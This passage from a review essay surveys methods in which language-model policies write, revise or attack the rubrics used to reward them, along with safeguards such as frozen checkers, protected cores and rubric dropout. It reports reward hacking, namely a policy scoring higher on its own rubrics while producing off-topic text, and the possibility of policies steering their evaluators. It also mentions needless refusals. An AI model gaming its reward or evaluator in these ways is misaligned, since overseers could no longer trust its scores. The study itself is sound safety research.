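In Alibaba's *EvoRubric*, one model both answers prompts and writes criteria for scoring the answers. The policy first produces eight responses to a prompt. Given those responses, a static base rubric, and up to ten criteria saved from earlier rounds, it then proposes four sets of new criteria. It earns reward for criteria that are valid and that separate the responses, and for sets that rank the responses much as the other sets do. It loses reward for proposing too many criteria. For each response, it earns the sum of the scores under the base rubric and the evolving criteria.

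A frozen copy of the starting model checks each new criterion. It rejects those that contradict medical facts, duplicate the base rubric, reward length for its own sake or demand irrelevant formatting. It also rejects trivial criteria, such as one that rewards advice to consult a doctor when nothing in the case calls for it. A separate model grades the responses. Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the resulting policies averaged 56.3 with 8 billion parameters and 61.1 with 14 billion, compared with 52.9 and 59.1 for policies trained on static rubrics. The evaluator, a Claude model, was not used in training.

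Three annotators also compared medical answers from this policy and from the one trained on GPT-4.1's revisions, without knowing which was which. Overall, they preferred this policy's answers on 48% of 50 prompts and the other's on 38%. Its largest advantage was in conciseness, while the other policy was more often preferred for completeness. Training on medical rubrics does not have to produce the bloated answers that static rubrics encouraged in earlier experiments.

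The check on new criteria greatly reduced the share of invalid ones. When the annotators examined the saved criteria for 20 medical prompts, that share had risen with the check from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the check, it rose from 12.1% to 39.1%, and after the fourth pass 30 of the 192 saved criteria conflicted with medical facts and 10 rewarded length. The policy trained on these unchecked criteria scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, below the model before training. A developer who looked only at HealthBench would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because the policy scored 43.1 there, well above the static result.

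When prompts have known answers, those answers can be used to check the criteria. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, had a policy write criteria for its own reasoning on mathematics problems. A criterion passes only if some attempts meet it and others do not, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right answer. The policy's reward for writing criteria is the share that pass. The right answers are a reliable check because the policy cannot change them, but the test is noisy in small groups of attempts. If four of eight attempts are right and an irrelevant criterion holds for four of the eight, it passes by chance about 24% of the time. Open-ended tasks have no known answers to check against.

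Chen and colleagues propose replacing fixed alternation with a method that stores pairs of responses the old rubric scored almost equally and rewards the rubric writer for criteria that widen the gap between their scores. The method treats the response with the higher old score as the better one and breaks exact ties with a fixed rule. The writer can therefore earn reward for separating two responses even when its criterion favors the worse one.

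### Taking over from an outside author

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slower loop. In each round, the current policy searches the web for evidence about each prompt, writes a rubric from what it finds, and then trains on the rubrics for 1,000 prompts. The improved policy writes the rubrics for the next round. Its input includes the prompt and the search results but not its earlier responses, so its earlier behavior affects the new rubrics only through the weights that training has changed. The paper describes no reward for writing good rubrics.

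Rubrics from the third round of an 8-billion-parameter policy led to a slightly lower average than the rubrics that came with the training data on three research benchmarks (49.4 against 51.0), but a higher average on three tests of expert knowledge (73.0 against 68.9). To check whether the extra rounds of training explained this, the researchers retrained the original policy using only the third-round rubrics. The results were about the same, so the rubrics themselves seem to have made the difference.

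Searching for evidence is meant to keep the criteria from being superficial, but it does not prevent errors. For a question about preventing strokes, the first-round rubric rewarded answers that recommended the blood thinner warfarin together with newer drugs that normally replace it. The second-round rubric corrected this and added precise dosing rules. This is one selected case, but it shows that a policy can improve on its own earlier criteria.

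The researchers then pushed a 30-billion-parameter policy past the point where they would normally stop.

| Round | Average reward | Score on research benchmarks | Share of rewards near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 24.9% |

By the fourth round, the policy was writing fluent text that had little to do with the question, and it was scoring higher than ever on its own rubrics. Training broke down in the fifth round, when the responses to a prompt became nearly identical and the updates shrank to almost nothing.

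The last column of the table gives an earlier warning than the benchmark scores. If $P_n$ is the share of extreme rewards in round $n$, the researchers recommend stopping when

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\; 2P_{n-1})$$

In round 3 the threshold was 15%, since twice the previous share was only 10.8%. The share reached 19.5%, so the rule gave a warning one round before the collapse. It also gave a correct warning for a 14-billion-parameter policy, whose performance declined for a different reason, with rewards falling instead of rising. Two cases are little evidence, though, especially since the researchers tested the rule on the runs they describe.

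### The rubric and the answer in one response

The incentive is most direct in Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, where the policy writes a rubric and then an answer within the same response. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,G + 0.5\,S + 0.2\,F$$

Here $G$ is the answer's score under a reference rubric from an existing dataset, $S$ is its score under the rubric the policy just wrote, and $F$ rewards the correct format and a suitable number of criteria. $F$ is highest at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen.

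With these weights, a policy can gain by writing an easy rubric. Suppose it writes ten demanding criteria and its answer meets 60% of them. It gets 0.5 from the last two terms. With ten trivial criteria that its answer always meets, it would get 0.7. The demanding rubric gives the policy a higher total only if it leads to an answer whose reference score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.67 higher. The rule on the number of criteria doesn't prevent this.

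Training did not produce that outcome. On three tests of instruction following, policies trained with the full reward averaged 57.9, compared with 54.0 for policies that reasoned freely and learned only from the reference rubrics. Policies that wrote a rubric first but earned reward only from the reference rubrics averaged 56.8, so much of the gain comes from writing the rubric, which serves partly as a plan for the answer. Training was short, with the best results after about 90 steps, and a longer run might turn out differently.

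When Yu and colleagues removed the reward for the number of criteria, the trained policy wrote an average of 4.5 criteria on a set of open-ended tasks instead of 8.3. Its answers met 45.6% of the experts' criteria for those tasks, down from 50.1%. They had added that reward to stop the policy from writing only a few trivial criteria, but the shorter rubrics mostly combined several requirements into one criterion, which does not necessarily make the rubrics easier to meet.

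They also tested whether the rubrics were useful beyond the policy that wrote them by giving them to another model as a guide for judging responses. That model was right 71.7% of the time with rubrics from before reinforcement learning, 74.6% with rubrics from a policy trained on the reference rubrics alone, and 68.1% with rubrics from a policy trained only to satisfy its own criteria. This last policy still followed instructions well, so its rubrics had become better suited to producing its own answers but worse as a general standard.

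### A flaw that every response shares

A rubric writer that looks for differences between responses can miss a fault that all of them have. *EvoRubric* instructs its rubric writer to avoid criteria that apply to all responses equally and to focus on what distinguishes them.

In the earlier sodium bicarbonate case, about 150 mEq is safe. Suppose all eight responses recommend 780 mEq without a warning, but differ in whether they show the calculation and interpret the base deficit. The writer adds criteria for both, and no criterion covers the dose. The policy learns to present its calculation more clearly but keeps recommending the overdose.

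Even if the writer notices the error, the criterion may not last. All eight responses fail it, so their scores on it do not vary, and *DR Tulu*'s filter would delete it along with the saturated criteria. *RARE* would keep the criterion if it were already in the rubric, but it replaces criteria only when they are saturated, so an omission from the original rubric might remain. Chen and colleagues' method excludes groups of nearly identical responses from the rubric writer's training.

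Keeping such a criterion matters most when the policy is only occasionally right. If 2% of its responses recommend the safe dose, a group of eight contains at least one of them about 15% of the time. The criterion will reward that response if it is still in the rubric. Otherwise, the writer has to recognize that the one unusual answer is right and the other seven are wrong.

The example is inferred from the rules of these methods, and none of the papers behind them reports how often it happens. It suggests that training first removes the faults that only some responses have, because comparing responses exposes them, and that the remaining faults are increasingly those the responses share. A base rubric written without reference to the responses gives some protection, but only if its author knew about the safe dose.

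### Whether a policy has steered its rubric

A policy steers its rubric if training favors responses or criteria because they lead to a rubric the policy can satisfy more easily. Ding and colleagues warn that training a policy and its evaluator together "may amplify shared biases or spurious preferences", especially when both come from the same base model. But none of the papers on these methods shows that a policy has steered its rubric.

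The collapse of the 30-billion-parameter policy, which wrote its own rubrics, is the closest evidence that rubrics can become easier for the policy during training. Its reward rose as its work got worse. But the rubrics may have become easier, or the policy may have become better at exploiting rubrics that were no easier than before. Scoring the same responses with the rubrics from each round would distinguish the two explanations. The invalid criteria in *EvoRubric* are evidence that a rubric writer's standards can decline during training, but not that the decline made the rubrics easier for the policy. It is similarly unclear whether the short rubrics in *Think-with-Rubrics* were easier for the policy.

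The evidence for the benefits is stronger, though it does not support revision in general. In matched comparisons, several teams' own methods beat static rubrics by two to six points, and most of the tests used criteria that the policy could not affect. Any steering in those runs was too weak to cancel the gains that the tests measured. But the same teams often found that other researchers' methods did no better than static rubrics. The most successful versions also kept some fixed standard, such as a base rubric, a reference rubric or a frozen checker. When researchers removed that standard or kept the loop running, the criteria or the policy got worse.

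A direct test of steering would compare two policies that independent experts rate equally but whose responses differ in consistent ways. The same rubric writer would write a separate set of criteria after reading each policy's responses, and a grader would score both policies under both sets. If each policy scored higher under the criteria its own responses had prompted, the responses would be shifting the rubric in that policy's favor. Repeating the test during training would show whether that advantage grows, as it should if training reinforces the responses that produce it.

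## Ways to limit influence over rubric authors

Trying to sway a rubric author is worthwhile when the chance of success, $p$, times the gain, $S$, exceeds the cost of the attempt, $c$. Developers can lower $p$ by choosing authors who are hard to sway, raise $c$ by making rubrics hard to change, and lower $S$ by having authors write the criteria before anyone can predict who will gain. They can also give more people a say in the criteria, or look for signs of influence afterwards. Research on these remedies mostly measures the quality of the resulting models or rubrics, so the case that they limit influence rests largely on reasoning about how they work.

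### Authors who are harder to sway

An author model from another family is less likely to share the policy's habits, but Chen and colleagues note that developers who prompt an outside model for rubrics inherit its limits and running costs. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, cost is a main reason for letting the policy take over from the outside author. The policy is therefore often the cheapest author, though it is also the least independent. It is uncertain how much a developer gains by paying for an outside model, since models from different families tend to overlook similar things.

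Having a separate organization write the criteria protects against pressure from inside the company. If the writers work elsewhere, a product manager whose bonus depends on a warm tone can't spend a week lobbying them. But the company is still the organization's customer and can leave if it dislikes the criteria. Auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay their fees.

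Developers could also pay rubric authors the same amount regardless of what the trained model does. Hourly pay already comes close to this, but the experts who write criteria for data companies still depend on a reviewer to accept their work. This arrangement would help more if the reviewer also had no stake in the model's score. However, an author with no stake in the results has less reason to write good criteria.

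Another option is to keep the author from seeing the policy's outputs. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) generates each question and its weighted rubric from a passage in a scientific or technical document before training begins. The policy sees only the question, while the grader also sees the passage. Since the criteria come from a document, a reviewer can check them against it. But an author who can't see the outputs can't close loopholes that the policy finds during training. The author can also still write an easy rubric, because almost any model can meet some requirements, such as answering in complete sentences.

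### Rubrics that are harder to change

Freezing a rubric before training is the simplest way to protect it from pressure during the run. Developers who want to keep revising can instead record every change, or lock part of the rubric and leave the rest adjustable. *AMARIS* does both, and its author model, GPT-5.1, records the edits in each update, the reasons for them and the earlier evidence it consulted.

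Those records are long. In three training runs of 400 steps each, the author model made 3,480 edits, or about 1,160 per run. Most of them changed the weight or wording of an existing criterion. A person could read every edit but might not notice a slant that built up through many small weight changes.

Access to past records and analyses made the rubric author more consistent. Changes that it reversed within eight steps, such as raising a weight and then lowering it, fell from 118 to 75 across the three runs. This is evidence of stability, though an author with a steady bias would also make few reversals. The whole system, which also analyzes every response, uses about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. It adds about 5% to training time when it runs in the background and about 92% when training has to wait for it.

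In *AMARIS*, the author model may not edit the text of a protected core of criteria. One chemistry question has a single protected criterion, worth 1 point, for the correct equation. After an update, the adjustable criteria offered 3.5 points for putting the answer in one complete, clearly marked block and 1.2 for clean formatting, so correctness accounted for 1 of the 5.7 positive points. Although the update had slightly raised that share, from 1 of 6.5, the example shows how an author could weaken a protected criterion by adding points to other criteria. A developer could prevent this by guaranteeing the core a fixed share of the total.

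A developer who considers a safety criterion essential should put it in the core, because the adjustable criteria outside the core can change during training. Between the first and last 80 steps, the average number of adjustable safety criteria fell from 4.00 to 2.20, and the number about correctness fell from 5.95 to 3.85. Criteria for optional extras, such as examples, rose from 1.05 to 6.55. This follows from the author model's instructions to give less weight to basics that the policy has mastered. Some of the decline may have been an improvement, because needless refusals were a common problem early in training. In one case, the policy at first refused to say whether a patient who had missed a dose of amoxicillin should double the next one, but after an update it correctly advised against doubling.

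*MetaRubric* warns that revising a rubric in response to the policy's outputs "risks drifting toward what the policy already does", so it allows revisions to clarify any criterion but not to change what it requires. For example, a rubric author may change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" if that is what the original rubric meant. The method accepts a revision only if it brings the grader's verdicts on held-out responses closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged.

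The weights change by a fixed rule:

$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g},\qquad \tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

Here $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the criterion's level of importance, $\tau_g$ is an adjustment shared by a group of similar criteria, $L_g$ is how often the policy fails that group, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. A group gains weight when the policy fails it more often than average, so the policy cannot make a requirement count for less by neglecting it. The researchers also cap the adjustments. If each level of importance had twice the base weight of the one below, an adjustment could at most double or halve a weight.

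Even with these limits, the author revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria and 61% of those in a set of dental X-ray tasks. The limits also preserve the first author's mistakes, and would preserve any slant in the original rubric. *MetaRubric* rewrites existing criteria but does not add new ones, so if the original rubric omits the safe dose, no revision will add it.

### Criteria written before the models exist

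If authors finish a rubric before the candidate models exist, nobody can know which model it will favor. Milgrom and Roberts expected influence over rules to stay modest under certain conditions, one of which is that people can't easily predict who will gain from the rules. Finishing the rubric first comes close to meeting that condition. The physicians who wrote the criteria for HealthBench, for example, could not have tailored them to a model trained a year later.

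Writing the criteria early works less well against a rubric author who wants a certain kind of answer. A doctor who thinks that models should refer more patients to doctors knows which criterion to write, whatever models come later. Early criteria also have more time to become outdated. Once the criteria are public, developers can train on them, as *Rubrics as Rewards* and *MetaRubric* did with parts of HealthBench. Keeping the criteria secret would prevent this, but it would also keep the public from examining them.

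### Published principles and public input

Publishing the criteria lets outsiders object to them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this case for Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, because people can debate these more easily than the unexplained choices of hired raters. The same argument applies to a short shared rubric. For a dataset with 155,000 criteria, a developer could at least publish the instructions it gave the model that wrote them.

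Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further and let members of the public propose principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, participants suggested guidelines for AI behavior and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

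A vote makes the principles harder to capture, because a lobbyist would have to sway many participants instead of a few employees. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that majority rule also binds the participants who disagree with the chosen principles. The four people who led the project still had discretion after the vote, because they turned the public's statements into principles. There is no sign that they slanted the result, but someone who wanted to influence the constitution would have had reason to approach them.

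Training with rubrics also requires someone to turn the principles into criteria and weights. If the public approved a principle such as honesty, someone would still have to decide what the grader should count as honest and how many points an honest answer should earn. *C3AI* adds that, as of early 2025, nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Without such tests, the public can't tell whether its input changed the model's behavior in the way it wanted.

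### Looking for influence afterwards

A developer can check a policy against a standard that was not used to train it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs at least 20 times as much per token, both scored the policy's answers on the hardest HealthBench cases. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising and reached 72%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A developer who watched only GPT-4o-mini's score would have kept training while the answers got worse.

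This check detects exploitation better than influence. A growing gap between the two graders means the cheaper one is giving more undeserved credit. But if someone slanted the training rubric and the grader applied it correctly, the two might still agree. The benchmark would reveal the slant only if its criteria covered the affected behavior, and Ding and colleagues showed that harmful edits to a rubric can pass a benchmark.

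Comparing rubrics from independent authors is a more direct test. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which clinicians and a language model each write criteria from the same patient encounter. One grader then applies both rubrics to the same clinical notes, and the researchers compare the rankings. Because the cases, notes and grader are the same, any difference in the rankings is probably due to the rubrics.

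But honest authors also disagree. When Dhole compared scores under model-written and human-written rubrics, the rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.55. The same author's rubrics also vary from one attempt to the next. In *RUBAS*, scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those under a human-revised version by an average of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same examples five times, the scores differed by about as much, 0.120. A developer would therefore need several drafts from each author to know whether the difference between authors is larger than the variation among one author's drafts.

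Agreement among models can also mislead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that finds rubric clauses on which model graders disagree and rewrites them without using human judgments. This increased the graders' agreement with one another but not with people. If several author models agree on a criterion, they may all have missed the same problem.

### Repairing a rubric before training

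*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, for finding loopholes in a rubric before the policy can find them. It starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt. An attacker model then tries to write a response that meets every criterion but still fails the task. In one example, the rubric's only criterion is that the response names the capital of France, and a response that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks.

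An attack succeeds if the grader gives the response full marks and a quality judge without access to the criteria or scores confirms a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

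The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed response. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement there came from better criteria, not longer lists.

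The researchers also trained three Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. With RubricArmor, the smallest policy had a length-corrected win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.8% for the best rival method. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 42.2%. RubricArmor needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training.

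RubricArmor offers some of the benefit of revising a rubric without letting the policy's outputs affect it. But its checks are not independent of the rubric's author, because the same model, by default Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes, attacks, judges, repairs and reviews the rubric. If that model is biased toward ending every medical answer with a disclaimer, the attacker is unlikely to report a needless disclaimer as a defect, and the judge may not recognize it as one. A company could also instruct the model to favor the company's products in all five roles. Using an unrelated model or a human expert as the quality judge would be a stronger check.

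### Varying which criteria count

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric's text unchanged but randomly ignores some of its criteria at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues always keep at least three criteria for a prompt and score all the responses in the group on the ones that remain. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The method requires no extra grading, because the grader still checks every criterion and the software discards some of the verdicts.

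For Qwen3-8B, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on the hard HealthBench cases and from 50.4 to 57.4 on a science benchmark. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and at 60% the medical score was slightly lower than without dropout. Dropout slows the decline in scores but does not stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. On the medical benchmark, peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford the stronger grader might do about as well there by stopping training at the peak.

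Some rubrics contain several versions of the same requirement. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing them together, which improved the results further.

Their mathematics also shows why dropout does little about a biased author. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for response $i$ minus the group's average verdict, so that the response's lead over its group is $u_i=\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has

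$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

The method may discourage exploitation because it gives training a noisier signal from responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 5 points because of one criterion with a weight of 10, and another leads by 5 because of ten criteria with a weight of 1 each. When half the criteria are dropped, the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first response and 0.8 for the second. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

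Dropout doesn't reduce the average share of influence held by a biased author's criterion. It shrinks the average effect of every criterion by the same factor, and GRPO removes that factor when it standardizes the rewards. If someone has persuaded the author to reward mentions of a company's product, dropout removes that criterion from half the steps, but it removes each of the others equally often.

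### Frozen rubrics go stale, and revised ones can be swayed

A frozen rubric stops distinguishing between responses as the policy improves, and nobody can close its loopholes. Each revision fixes some of this but gives the policy, or anyone with a stake in the result, another chance to influence the criteria. A simple model shows how a developer might balance the two. Suppose a rubric loses $s$ points of usefulness with every step since its last revision, and each revision adds a slant that costs $\delta$ points for the rest of the run. If the run lasts $T$ steps and the author revises the rubric every $L$ steps, the average loss is

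$$\frac{sL}{2}+\frac{\delta}{2}\left(\frac{T}{L}-1\right)$$

The first term is the loss from staleness and the second is the loss from accumulated slant. The total is smallest when $L=\sqrt{\delta T/s}$. For example, if $T=400$, $s=0.01$ and $\delta=0.25$, the best interval is 100 steps, with an average loss of 0.9 points. The average loss is 2 points if the rubric is never revised and 4.9 if it is revised every 10 steps. If each revision added four times as much slant, the best interval would only double, to 200 steps. An author who is fairly easy to sway should therefore still revise sometimes, but less often.

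These numbers are invented, and a careful reviewer could remove slant before it builds up. But some evidence suggests that revising less often has little effect on performance. *AMARIS* varied the interval between updates from one step to eight, and scores on six of seven benchmarks changed by at most 0.7 points. Revising every eight steps would give reviewers 50 updates to examine instead of 400.

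A developer could also revise the rubric during a trial run, freeze the final version and train a fresh policy on it. The new policy could not affect the criteria, although the trial policy would have, and outside reviewers could examine a single text before the real run. Both *AMARIS* and *MetaRubric* tested final rubrics in this way, with opposite results. *AMARIS* tested one rubric shared by all prompts, and *MetaRubric* tested small Qwen models on the hard HealthBench cases and a dental benchmark.

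| Rubric during training | *AMARIS*, science | *AMARIS*, medicine | *MetaRubric*, medicine | *MetaRubric*, dental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 9.9 | 22.0 |
| Final version, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Revised throughout | 41.2 | 35.5 | 13.0 | 26.4 |

In *AMARIS*, training with the final rubric frozen did nearly as well as revising the rubric continuously. The 0.3-point gap in science is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. In *MetaRubric*, the final rubric was no better than the first, and almost all of the benefit came from revising during the run. *MetaRubric* suggests that the order of updates matters because each one responds to the policy's current mistakes. Weights that suit a policy late in training may be wrong for one that is just starting. A trial run may therefore help more when revision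 improves the criteria than when it mainly changes their weights. *MetaRubric* trained only one policy per configuration, so chance could account for part of the difference.

### Who chooses the independent author

A developer that selects the independent author can use that choice to get the rubric it wants. It could ask five organizations for rubrics, train a policy on each, and keep the rubric whose results looked best. Even if every author were honest, the developer's preferences would still determine which criteria were used. A company can influence its chief executive's pay in a similar way by choosing which peer companies to compare it with.

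The developer could reduce this problem by approving a list of authors in advance and choosing one at random once the prompts are final. With five authors on the list, someone who has swayed one of them has only a one-in-five chance of benefiting from the same effort. People could still lobby over who is on the list, and the stakes would be high if it applied to many models. But outsiders could examine five names much more easily than thousands of criteria.

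A reviewer also needs to check the rubric, but may have the same weaknesses as its author. If a reviewer misses a slanted criterion 20% of the time, two reviewers who make independent mistakes will both miss it 4% of the time, but two copies of the same model might both miss it nearly 20% of the time. The most useful second reviewer is one with different training and interests from the first, such as a patients' group alongside a panel of physicians.

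Making the rubric's author and checker independent merely moves the problem if the developer picks both and can replace either after seeing the results, because anyone who wants to influence the rubric can lobby the developer as before. The problem shrinks if the developer has to commit to both before training and publish any later change. Anyone seeking influence then has to act earlier, with less knowledge of what will work, and is more likely to be noticed.

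A developer that uses an independent author also gives up some of its legitimate say in how its product behaves, and the author may misunderstand what the developer's customers need. The developer could keep that say by publishing the principles itself and leaving the criteria and weights to the author. Someone would then need the authority to settle disputes over whether a criterion follows from a principle.
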